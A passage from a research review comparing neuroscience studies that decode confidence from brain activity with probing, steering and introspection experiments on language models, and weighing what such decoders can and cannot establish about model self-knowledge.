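4. Train a classifier on some of the patterns to find a boundary between the two groups.
5. Test the classifier on the patterns left out, then repeat with a different portion left out and average the results.

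If the two groups are the same size, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (Cortese, Amano and colleagues, 2016) used a form of logistic regression to decode confidence from voxel activities. Many probes for language models also use logistic regression, with the entries of a hidden state as inputs. Suppose a brain region has only two voxels, with activities of (3, 1) on a high-confidence trial and (1, 3) on a low-confidence one. The average activity is 2 on both trials, so the average alone can't distinguish them. A decoder with weights of 1 and −1 and no constant gives a weighted sum of 2 on the first trial and −2 on the second, which correspond to probabilities of high confidence of 0.88 and 0.12.

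Testing on separate data is essential because there are usually far more voxels than trials. Cortese and colleagues used a parietal region with about 1,800 voxels and had at most 120 suitable trials per person. With those numbers, a linear boundary can almost always separate the training trials perfectly, even if the labels are random. Their method discards most of the voxels to reduce this problem, but only accuracy on new trials can show that a decoder has learned a real pattern.

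### Confidence in perception and memory

Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, asked whether confidence has the same pattern of brain activity in different kinds of task. They scanned 30 people and analysed the data from 24. In the perception task, people chose the brighter of two words or abstract shapes. In the memory task, they studied nine items and then, from each pair they were shown, picked the one they had studied. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about equally often, 77% in perception and 78% in memory.

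In half of the blocks, people rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In the other half, they pressed whichever number the computer highlighted. These "follow" trials involved the same display and finger movements but required no judgement of confidence.

The decoder used one high-confidence and one low-confidence pattern from each of three scanning runs per task. Morales and colleagues tested it within a task by training it on two runs and testing it on the third. They tested it across tasks by training it on all six patterns from one task and testing it on the six from the other. In a third test, they trained it on confidence ratings and tested whether it could separate right from wrong answers on the follow trials, where people gave no rating. They also ran this test in reverse and combined the results.

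| Region | Predicts confidence within a task | Predicts confidence across tasks | Transfers between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain | yes, 62% | no | yes, weakly |
| Left rostrolateral prefrontal cortex | no | no | no |
| Medial frontal area (dorsal anterior cingulate and pre-supplementary motor area) | not after correction for multiple tests | yes | yes, weakly |
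| Precuneus, on the midline towards the back | no | yes | no |

The results for confidence within and across tasks come from 22 people, after two others were excluded because they had not used both halves of the scale in every run. Morales and colleagues conclude that the brain has two kinds of confidence signal, a general one in the medial frontal area and the precuneus and a task-specific one in the right prefrontal region. Whether confidence signals are general or task-specific is also a question for language models, where only some probes transfer between question sets.

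The evidence for this division is modest. A pattern that predicts confidence across tasks should also predict it within each task, yet decoding from the precuneus succeeded only across tasks. The across-task decoder may have benefited from having six training patterns instead of four, and failing to find a signal with so little data is weak evidence that it is absent. The transfer to correctness is also tentative, because the p-values of 0.015 and 0.027 were both above the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers used in their main tests.

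An accuracy of 62% is low compared with most language model probes, but Morales and colleagues point out that it is high for this part of the brain, where an earlier review put the typical result at 55%. *Confidence modulates the decodability of scene prediction during partially-observable maze exploration* (Katayama, Yoshida and Ishii, 2022) reports similar results from a very different task. People moved through a maze they had learned beforehand, starting from an unknown room. Occasionally they had to imagine the view from the next room, rate their confidence, and then choose the view from four pictures.

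In 25 people, decoders in four parietal and frontal regions separated high from low confidence with accuracies of 59% to 64%. The decoders used activity from before the choice, so they couldn't have depended on seeing the pictures. Katayama and colleagues also decoded which of six views a person had in mind, but accuracy in the best region was only 18.6%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. At least with this method, confidence was much easier to decode than the predicted view.

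### A signal that comes before the answer

fMRI is too slow to show whether a confidence signal arises before or after a decision that takes one second. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, can follow changes within milliseconds but is much less precise about where they occur. Gherman and Philiastides (2018), in *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions*, recorded both at once in 24 people.

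In a study by Gherman and Philiastides, people watched a cloud of moving dots, decided whether it was drifting left or right, and then rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. The difficulty stayed the same throughout, and people were right 75% of the time. Gherman and Philiastides trained a classifier to separate high-confidence from low-confidence trials by the pattern across the EEG sensors. Its performance peaked on average 708 milliseconds after the dots appeared, before people gave their answer at 994 milliseconds and then rated their confidence.

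They then applied the classifier to medium-confidence trials, which it had not seen in training. The scores fell between those for high and low confidence, as one would expect if the signal varied by degree. Scores were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but they also differed between the three confidence levels even among right answers, so accuracy alone can't explain the signal.

A common alternative explanation for a probe's success is that it detects how difficult the question is. Gherman and Philiastides could test the equivalent explanation directly, because everyone saw the same sequences of dots twice. The average correlation between people's first and second confidence ratings was only 0.02, so differences between the displays can't account for the ratings, which must have depended on something that varied inside the person. Lapses of attention lasting several trials also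 explained little, since the previous five ratings predicted only 7% of the variation in the next one.

The researchers searched the fMRI data for activity that varied with the strength of the EEG signal from trial to trial. They found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the midline behind the forehead. They had not found this region using the ratings alone, possibly because a rating also reflects whatever happens between the decision and the report. The correlation doesn't show that the region produces confidence.

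### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

Cortese and colleagues tested cause and effect. In the first stage, 17 people in a scanner judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The meaning of the buttons changed at random between trials, so a decoder couldn't read confidence from preparation for a particular finger movement.

Decoders distinguished right answers from wrong ones in all eight brain regions tested, including the visual areas. Decoders for confidence worked mostly in the frontal and parietal regions. This contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers drew ten samples of trials and kept the one that gave the best results in the frontal and parietal regions. But they found the same pattern when they averaged all ten samples.

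They then tested whether confidence simply follows the strength of the visual evidence. They trained a decoder to tell whether a person had seen leftward or rightward motion. Its output was positive for one direction and negative for the other, and its distance from zero measured the strength of the evidence. This distance predicted whether people were right, but it didn't reliably predict how confident they were, whichever brain region the decoder used.

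Despite that result, sensory evidence may still play a part in confidence. When 32 people judged the tilt of striped patterns, they tended to report more confidence on trials where activity in their visual cortex specified the tilt more precisely. The two results could differ because of the task or the measure, since distance from a left–right boundary is a cruder summary than the precision of an estimated angle.

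In the second stage, ten people returned for neurofeedback, a method that researchers have since adapted for language models. Each person lay in the scanner and tried to enlarge a disc on the screen by changing their brain activity. They weren't told how to do this, but they earned more money for a larger disc. The disc's size depended on how closely their activity matched the decoder's pattern for high confidence in one part of the experiment and for low confidence in the other. Each part took two days, with at least a week between the parts. Half the group started with high confidence and half with low.

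Participants didn't know what the training was for. They reported strategies such as counting or thinking about food, and when asked which half had come first, five guessed correctly and four incorrectly. (The researchers could not reach the tenth.)

After the training, confidence in the dots task moved in the intended direction in 16 of 20 cases (nine of ten for high confidence and seven of ten for low), while accuracy did not change. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 16 or more would be 0.6%. Cortese and colleagues estimated that high-confidence training in the first week raised ratings by 0.37 points on the four-point scale. The effect of low-confidence training was about a third as large, and the effects in the second week were much weaker.

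The researchers trained the feedback decoder only on trials with right answers, so it couldn't have learned the difference between right and wrong. People who produced the high-confidence pattern more successfully on the second day had larger increases in confidence, with a correlation of 0.70. For low confidence the correlation was only 0.08, and the evidence for the low-confidence training is weaker overall. The average effect of that training was just significant (p = 0.047) after the researchers scaled up the second-week results. Everyone also received both kinds of training, so any drift back towards a person's usual confidence in the second week would have counted as a success.

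Cortese and colleagues think it unlikely that the training changed only how people used the confidence scale, not their confidence itself. This is partly because a simple shift towards higher ratings should affect right and wrong answers alike, whereas high-confidence training mainly raised ratings for wrong answers. They concede that the question is hard to settle, because a critic can always say that an experiment changed only what people reported.

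Miao and Ungar did a closely similar experiment in a language model by steering Mistral-7B. They shifted its average confidence rating by far more, but they steered the model only while it wrote ratings, so they could not test whether steering would also change its answers.

### Holding accuracy constant

Another way to separate confidence from accuracy is to find conditions in which people or animals are equally accurate but differently confident. Monkeys can't give a percentage, so researchers infer their confidence from a choice. After seeing the moving dots, a monkey can report their direction by looking towards one of two targets, and it gets a reward if it is right. On some trials it can instead look towards an opt-out target, which earns a smaller but certain reward. A monkey that turns down the opt-out is presumably fairly confident.

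Odegaard, Grimaldi and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Superior colliculus neuronal ensemble activity signals optimal rather than subjective confidence*. They recorded from the superior colliculus, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from the cortex and helps control decisions and eye movements. They distinguish optimal confidence, which always rises and falls with the chance of being right, from subjective confidence, which is what an animal believes and may be mistaken.

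In the first experiment, accuracy and confidence varied together, as in most earlier work. A decoder predicted the monkeys' choices from the activity of many neurons, and its predictions were more accurate when the monkeys had turned down the opt-out than when they had not been offered it. On its own, this result could be taken as a signal of confidence.

In the second experiment, the researchers used two sets of dot displays on which the monkeys were equally accurate but opted out at different rates. The decoder did about equally well on both sets. If the colliculus signalled subjective confidence, the decoder should have done better on the set where the monkeys opted out less. Odegaard and colleagues conclude that the colliculus probably signals optimal confidence and is unlikely to play a critical role in subjective confidence.

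The decoder predicted the monkeys' choices, not their confidence, so it might have missed a confidence signal in a few neurons. *Superior colliculus signals decisions rather than confidence* (Grimaldi, 2018) examined the neurons one by one and found only a few with a distinct confidence signal. This supports the original conclusion, except for those few neurons.

The same design would suit language models. A researcher could choose two groups of questions that a model answers with equal accuracy but different stated confidence, then test whether a probe's scores differ between the groups. A difference would be good evidence that the probe responds to stated confidence, or something related to it, rather than to accuracy.

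Research on memory has found a similar separation. *Monitoring the Mind* (Do Lam, Axmacher and colleagues, 2012) reports that earlier imaging work linked people's predictions that they would remember something to the medial prefrontal cortex, and success in storing it to the medial temporal lobe. *Differential Neural Correlates Underlie Judgment of Learning and Subsequent Memory Performance* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2015) also distinguishes the two. Participants studied words for a test the next day and predicted their memory for only half of them, because making a prediction can affect what people remember.

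However, Bang and Fleming found in *Distinct encoding of decision confidence in human medial prefrontal cortex* that activity in this region follows how well a person can expect to do and is also related to how confident that person feels.

### Reported confidence and correctness

Many brain studies decode the confidence a person reports, while most model studies decode whether an answer is right. If someone names Sydney as the capital of Australia and reports high confidence, a decoder for reported confidence should give "high" and a decoder for correctness should give "wrong". Both would be working properly, so good performance by one is little evidence of how well the other would perform.

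*Thinking about thinking* (Vaccaro and Fleming, 2018) combined the results of 47 imaging studies with 2,215 participants in total. Of those studies, 36 examined how brain activity varies with the level of a person's confidence rating. Their combined results showed nine clusters of such activity, including areas of the prefrontal cortex, the insula and the precuneus. Only 11 studies examined why some people's ratings track their performance better than others', and their combined results were inconclusive. Neuroscientists therefore know much more about where activity varies with confidence than about what makes confidence accurate.

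Exceptions on the correctness side include *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025), a study of neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys watching moving dots. Shortly before the monkeys reported a choice, some of these neurons carried information about whether it was right. The researchers define confidence as information about correctness, which is reasonable but differs from the confidence a person or animal reports.

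The table places the main decoding studies by what the researchers tried to predict.

| | Reported confidence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Morales and colleagues; Gherman and Philiastides; Cortese and colleagues; Katayama and colleagues | Cortese and colleagues; Zylberberg and Shadlen; Odegaard and colleagues, indirectly |
| Language model | Kumaran and colleagues; Miao and Ungar | Gekhman and colleagues; Cho and colleagues; Sarfati and colleagues; Miao and Ungar |

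Cortese and colleagues found that right and wrong answers produce different patterns of brain activity even in visual areas, a difference few people would describe as metacognition. This finding is a closer precedent for a probe that detects a model's errors than the decoding of confidence from the prefrontal cortex, because confidence decoding predicts a person's own ratings, while the probe predicts labels from an answer key.

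The most useful comparisons come from decoding both correctness and confidence in the same people or the same model. Cortese and colleagues found that correctness could be decoded from more brain regions than confidence could, and Miao and Ungar found only a weak relation between the two signals in Qwen2.5-7B. Morales and colleagues found some overlap in two regions, where a decoder trained on one property could predict the other slightly better than chance. So the two signals are not completely separate in either brains or models, and the amount of overlap probably depends on the region or layer and on how closely the person's or model's confidence ratings follow accuracy.

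Performance figures from the two fields are also hard to compare. Brain researchers often report the percentage of patterns a decoder classifies correctly, while model researchers usually report AUROC. Brain decoders also have far noisier data and fewer examples. An accuracy of 62% for a brain decoder and an AUROC of 0.95 for a model are therefore not evidence that models represent their confidence more clearly than people do.

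### What a decoder does not establish

Neuroscientists have often assumed that if they can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this assumption the decoder's dictum. They argue that it is false and that decodability is a poor guide to the content of neural representations.

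One reason for doubt is that a decoder may use information that the brain does not. The researcher supplies the labels, and the decoder finds any difference in brain activity that predicts them, whether or not another part of the brain responds to that difference. If no part does, the researcher can read the information, but it plays no role in the person's thinking.

The motion decoder in the experiment by Cortese and colleagues may have read a signal from brain activity that had no detectable influence on what people reported. The decoder extracted a measure of evidence strength that predicted whether people were right, but their confidence ratings did not reliably follow this measure. A weak relation could have gone undetected with 17 people.

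A decoder can also predict confidence ratings from brain activity that reflects something other than confidence. In the experiment by Morales and colleagues, people gave low ratings with the index and middle fingers and high ratings with the ring and little fingers, so a decoder could have relied on finger movements alone. In a search of the whole brain, the researchers therefore excluded areas where a decoder trained on ratings could also predict which numbers people had pressed on the follow trials. Activity in the medial frontal area still predicted confidence across tasks.

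They didn't apply the exclusion to the four regions they had chosen in advance, but finger movements probably don't explain the result in the right prefrontal region. People used the same fingers in both tasks, so a decoder that relied on finger movements should have transferred from one task to the other, and the decoder for this region didn't.

Above-chance decoding accuracy rules out the possibility that a region has no information about confidence, but it establishes only that the activity pattern and the confidence label are related. Ritchie and colleagues don't propose abandoning decoding, and they suggest ways to better justify inferences from it.

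Evidence that links a signal to later behaviour is more informative. Gherman and Philiastides found that a stronger confidence signal on one trial made people more likely to repeat their choice on the next, but only when the dots moved in the same direction on both trials. Neurofeedback provides stronger evidence because researchers changed the pattern of brain activity and confidence changed with it. Evidence from probes of language models should be ranked the same way.

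### What model researchers gain and lack

Researchers can record every entry of every hidden state in a language model exactly, but fMRI measures brain activity much more coarsely. Each voxel combines the activity of many neurons, and the scanner that Morales and colleagues used took 2.34 seconds to produce one image of the brain. People in their perception task typically chose an answer in about 0.6 seconds, so a single image could cover the display, the decision and the start of the confidence rating.

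Interventions on a model are also much more exact than interventions on a brain. Kumaran and colleagues could replace one token's hidden state in one layer, rerun the same prompt and attribute any change in the rating to that replacement. Cortese and colleagues could not set a person's brain activity to a chosen pattern. They had to reward people for producing it, some people succeeded more than others, and other activity may have changed at the same time. To check for this, they tried to predict the trained patterns from activity in visual areas. They found only a weak relation, which is reassuring but less conclusive than an exact replacement.

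A person's brain state also never repeats exactly, so nobody can run the same trial twice with only one thing changed. With a model, a researcher can easily do this thousands of times. The results can still be hard to interpret, because adding a large vector can push a hidden state well outside its normal range. Researchers can test for this by adding random vectors of the same size.

Researchers who study language models lack an independent reason to treat a model's confidence report as a report of an experience. When a person gives a rating of 1 out of 4, researchers usually assume that the person feels unsure. They know from their own experience what doubt is like, and other people have similar brains and behave similarly when they express doubt. In the experiment by Gherman and Philiastides, for instance, people took longer to answer when they later reported less confidence.

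Cortese and colleagues discuss blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex can respond correctly to things they report not seeing. These patients say they are guessing even when they are right. Their performance alone would suggest that they see, so researchers rely on their reports to learn that the experience is missing or different.

A language model learns to write about confidence from text by people who describe their own doubts, and further training can change how it does so. It could therefore express doubt appropriately whether or not it experiences any. Decoding doesn't remove this difficulty, because a probe trained on stated confidence learns to predict the model's words or numbers. Even if the probe predicts them perfectly, it has only found a signal related to the report, which doesn't show whether the model feels unsure.

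## Whether a decodable signal is the model's own knowledge

Decoding a signal from someone's brain doesn't show that the person uses it, and the same is true of a probe and a language model. The claim that a model knows how reliable it is therefore needs more than a good probe. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A probe can predict from the model's hidden states whether its answers are right.
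2. The prediction reflects this model's own chance of error, not just how hard the question is for anyone.
3. The model uses the information that the probe reads.

The conclusion is that the model knows how reliable it is.

To test whether a signal can be decoded, researchers use the probe to score new answers, preferably ones the model wrote itself. Many probes pass, at least on the kinds of question used to train them. To test whether the signal is specific to the model, researchers can compare the probe with predictors that have no access to the model's hidden states, such as a classifier that reads only the text, or the confidence of other models. To test whether the model uses the signal, they can change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes, or offer the model a choice that it can make well only by using the signal.

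### Present, used and reportable

Information about a model's reliability is present if an observer can decode it from the hidden states. It is used if it affects what the model does next. It is reportable if the model can describe it accurately when asked, and if that description depends on the information itself rather than on a guess from the text.

A model can use information it can't report. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, cite an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, it relied on several internal mechanisms, including one that responded to sums near 92. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described steps it had not carried out. On another calculation, though, its description matched the steps it had used.

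A model can also report information that it barely uses. The models that Cao and colleagues tested gave lower ratings to problems they were likely to get wrong, but they did not consistently reason for longer on those problems.

### Question difficulty as a rival explanation

Suppose a probe predicts a model's errors with an AUROC of 0.80, and a classifier that reads only the questions reaches 0.78. Little of the probe's performance is then specific to the model, because anyone with the questions and some graded answers could have predicted the errors almost as well.

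The probe and the text classifier could still catch different errors, so the researcher should also train a classifier on both together. If it scores 0.81, the probe has added almost nothing to the text. If it scores 0.90, the probe has found something the text classifier missed, but the researcher should try a better text classifier before attributing the gain to the hidden states, since a crude one makes any probe look good.

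A second model's confidence is a stronger baseline than the question's wording, because it can be low on an obscure question even when nothing in the wording shows that the question is obscure. If that confidence predicts the probed model's errors as well as the probe does, the probe may be reading an estimate of difficulty that both models share.

In the Volvo example, all six candidates answered the same question, so its difficulty can't explain why the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW". But a second model that knew about buses could have produced the same ranking. This kind of probe may therefore measure whether an answer is true rather than how reliable this particular model is.

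### Self-assessments that models share

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) looks for self-knowledge specific to one model. It defines individuated metacognition as a model's ability to assess, without attempting a particular question, whether it can handle that question. The assessment must be specific to that model and go beyond what a signal shared with other models explains.

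The tests covered 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used six sets of 421 to 1,000 questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting a question, each model answered yes or no when asked if it could solve it without extra help, such as a background paragraph.

Ordinary correlation can understate agreement between yes-or-no answers. Suppose two models rank 100 questions identically by difficulty, but one says it can answer the easiest 80 and the other only the easiest 20. Their answers have a correlation of 0.25, although the models differ only in caution. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model says yes whenever its underlying confidence passes its own threshold. It estimates the correlation between the models' underlying confidence levels, which is 1 in this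 example.

Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to count the separate patterns in the models' answers. On general knowledge, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models seemed to share one ranking of the questions and to differ mainly in their thresholds. The pattern was weaker for law and MMLU-Pro. On mathematics and programming, the data violated an assumption of the method, so they treat those results as exploratory.

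A shared factor doesn't rule out self-knowledge. Accuracy on the general-knowledge questions also had a dominant factor, which explained about 68% of the variation, and if models mostly fail on the same questions, accurate self-assessments would mostly agree too. A better test is whether differences in confidence between models match differences in correctness. For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting took the difference in confidence and the difference in correctness on each question, then computed the rank correlation between them across all questions. A positive value means that when one model answers yes and the other answers no, the one that answers yes tends to do better.

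The average was only 0.037 on general knowledge, compared with 0.072 on MATH, one of the two sets of mathematics problems. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar overall accuracy, the relation disappeared on every set except MATH.

They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence judgement attached to its result. This preserves how well a model's confidence tracks its own accuracy but removes whatever the models have in common. Outside MATH, the shuffled correlations were higher than the real ones, so the use of crude yes-or-no answers can't fully explain the low correlations. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy to some extent, but in much the same way for all of them. Some of the remaining differences in accuracy may also be due to luck, such as a correct guess on a multiple-choice question, which no self-assessment could predict.

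The exception for MATH came from pairs in which only one model had been trained specifically in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether it could solve these problems, the reasoning model actually solved many of them. Moran and Whiting exclude such cases because their definition requires a judgement without an attempt. That is a reasonable way to isolate one ability, but a person who tries a problem and gets stuck also learns something about what they can do.

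### Consensus and simple classifiers

Moran and Whiting next chose representative models and asked each one the same confidence question 20 times. They used the share of yes answers as the model's own estimate. They compared it with the average judgement of all the models and with simple classifiers trained on features of the text, such as its length and words that express doubt. The table shows the AUROC of each method for predicting whether the model would be right.

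| Question set | Model | Own estimate | Consensus of models | Question text | Question text and the model's reasoning about its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
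| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| Programming | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |

The two rows for general knowledge show why a text classifier isn't enough to test for private knowledge. For GPT-4o, the consensus did slightly better than the model's own estimate (0.731), so most of what that estimate captured was probably available to other models as well. With only a text classifier for comparison, the estimate might have looked like private knowledge, because features of the question text predicted nothing.

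The consensus has an advantage because averaging many models cancels some of their individual errors. Its higher score doesn't prove that a model's own estimate adds nothing to the consensus. The classifiers also had an advantage, because they learned from marked answers and the models received none. The classifier that read the models' reasoning did better than the models' own estimates in four of the seven rows, which suggests that the reasoning contained clues that were missing from the final yes or no.

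This is good evidence against model-specific self-knowledge in brief stated judgements. It doesn't settle whether the hidden states contain such knowledge, since a model could have information about its own weaknesses and fail to express it. A researcher could test this with a probe by checking whether a second model's hidden states on the same questions predict the first model's errors as well as the first model's own hidden states do. This comparison is worth making because Ghosh and colleagues found that, on factual questions, a classifier using only the words often matched their probes.

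### Learning to report an activation

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can report on its hidden states. They adapted neurofeedback, which Cortese and colleagues used with people, and tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour. The directions they studied represented morality and general variation between sentences, not correctness.

They chose a direction in the hidden states and measured how far along it each sentence fell. They converted each measurement into a label, 0 or 1, and put a series of labelled sentences in the prompt. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence. The prompt didn't explain the labels, so the model had to work out their meaning from the examples.

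One direction came from a probe trained to separate moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict labels best for the morality direction. Among the principal components, it did better on those that explained much of the variation than on those that explained little. Its predictions remained well below what an ideal observer could achieve.

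The researchers also asked models to shift their hidden states towards one label. When the models could write their own sentence, they often succeeded, again mostly for the morality direction and the larger components. The shift was much smaller, but still present, when the researchers supplied the sentence. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than their hidden states.

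Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether a model needs to inspect its hidden states to do this. A label for the morality direction largely matches whether the sentence is immoral, which the model can judge from the sentence. They set two conditions for introspection. The task must require privileged access, so cues in the input can't be enough to solve it. It must also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own processing and doesn't just process the input.

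To remove the link with morality, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, which produced an arbitrary direction that still gave every sentence a definite label. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on these labels fell almost to that of always choosing the more common one. For the principal components, they trained a simple probe on the sentences' token vectors from before the first layer. It did as well as or better than the model's own predictions.

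The same problem appears in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and others, who asked models to predict which of three ranges a measure of their internal beliefs fell into. The measure compared a fact the model had learned with a false claim in the prompt. On one version of the task, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A probe that saw only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

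These controls show that the models could have succeeded without inspecting their hidden states, but not that they did. The shuffled labels are also a harsh test, because they may define a direction along which the hidden states vary very little, and Li and colleagues had already found that models report such directions poorly. A model that can access only some of its hidden states would also fail this test.

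The idea of privileged access is also difficult because a model computes its hidden states from the input, so an observer who ran a copy of the model could recover any of them from the text. It is more useful to ask whether a simpler process could do as well. Singh and colleagues describe a standard by Song and others that requires a model's self-reports to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model fails this standard if a text classifier that uses little computation is as reliable as its self-reports.

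The smaller shifts on supplied sentences are harder to attribute to the models' own text, because the models didn't write those sentences. But the prompt still contained the instruction and the examples, which can change the hidden states of everything that follows. The shifts show that a prompt can move hidden states along a chosen direction, but not that the model monitored its position along it.

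### Detecting an injected thought

Another experiment gives models information that is absent from the text. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for particular concepts to the hidden states of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. Some models reported the injections at a useful rate and made few false reports on normal trials. A classifier that read only the prompt could not have detected the injections, because they were made directly in the hidden states.

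Singh and colleagues accept that the design meets the condition of privileged access, but note that the model's state was also unusual on every injected trial. The model could have detected this without representing it as a change to its own processing. They therefore added a third kind of trial, which used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with text such as "You are obsessed with X."

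Singh and colleagues used open-weight models because outsiders can't alter Claude's hidden states. With only two answers available, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also often labelled trials with a manipulated prompt as injections. When the researchers added a third answer for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the three-way test.

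These models could report that something was unusual, but not where it came from. Their answers changed with the wording of the task, and Claude models might do better. Singh and colleagues also accept that knowing the source of a signal isn't the same as introspection. For example, a person can notice that they feel uneasy without knowing why.

### Acting on confidence

There is better evidence that models use a confidence signal than that they can inspect it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline and recorded the calibrated probability of each chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with an option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, up from 63.7% when it had to answer the full set.

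The earlier probabilities predicted which questions the model would decline. Their effect was about ten times that of question difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Three other models showed similar results. When the researchers told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a given percentage, it declined more often at higher percentages, and the earlier probabilities still helped predict its choices.

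They also steered Gemma 3 27B. It declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest setting towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. This is a large effect, but part of it follows from how they built the vector. They contrasted trials by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining. The model declines when declining is the most probable option, so a vector that increases this difference will reduce declining whether or not it represents confidence in an answer.

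The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to answering. That figure has the same weakness, since the shift nearly describes the outcome itself. The predictions from the first set of answers avoid this weakness because the researchers took those measurements when the model had no option to decline. But these predictions are correlations, and something else could affect both confidence and declining.

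The experiment also tested whether Gemma had knowledge of correctness beyond these confidence measures. A probe of its hidden states just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. The part of this signal not captured by the model's token probabilities and stated confidence did not predict when it declined (AUROC 0.51). Gemma therefore appeared to act on confidence rather than on a separate awareness of which answers were right. But because the probe found so little signal, the result may not apply to models and questions where correctness is easier to decode.

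### Games that don't ask for a rating

Stated confidence may only imitate how people write about doubt, so *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the opt-out tests that researchers give to animals.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. The goal is to maximise the team's correct answers. The prompt includes the teammate's record on earlier questions, which the model can use to decide when to delegate. Ackerman had tested the model on the same questions beforehand and could therefore check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong.

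The experiment tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on science questions and obscure factual questions, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Ackerman used partial correlations, which measure how two variables are related after removing what other variables explain. The controls included topic, question length and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

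After these controls, the correlation between a model's earlier correctness and its decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. The decision correlated more strongly with token entropy, at nearly 0.5 in the best model. Entropy is a fairer test of whether a model uses its uncertainty, because a model can act sensibly on its uncertainty even if that uncertainty predicts correctness poorly. Newer models generally did better.

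Even so, models often relied on misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they had done better than average on them. Some, especially OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

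The game shows that some models act on uncertainty that the measured features of a question don't explain, but not that this uncertainty is specific to each model. Ackerman didn't control for how other models did on the same questions, and a model could delegate well by using the difficulty ranking that Moran and Whiting found to be widely shared.

In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question again, without its earlier answer, and learns that the answer was wrong. This is sometimes untrue. If the model can anticipate what it would normally say, it should choose something else. Since answers also change for unrelated reasons, Ackerman compared this with a neutral prompt saying that the earlier response had been lost:

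lift = (change rate in the game − change rate with the neutral prompt) / (1 − change rate with the neutral prompt)

If a model changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% with the neutral prompt, the lift is 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38. A model that always changed its answer in the game would score 1. The best models scored about 0.5.

Ackerman checked whether simpler strategies could explain the changes. The models did better than chance on the questions they had first got wrong, which random guessing would not produce. Most also favoured their earlier second choice, which they would not have done if they were picking implausible options. Some models had higher entropy in the game, as if they had added noise. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

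Models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain. This fits poorly with the idea that a model predicts its answer and then avoids it, because a confident answer should be easier to predict. The prompt may instead lower the probability of the leading answer, which would produce more changes where the lead was small and would favour the second choice. The model would then be using its current ranking of the answers without needing to represent that ranking as its own.

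### Which representations can reach words

A model can report some of the information in its hidden states, but it also uses information that it can't report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) proposes a way to separate the two. Anthropic's companion post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this to the difference between the brain's automatic control of posture and a person's deliberate plan to go shopping.

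The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to a hidden state would affect the words the model writes. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

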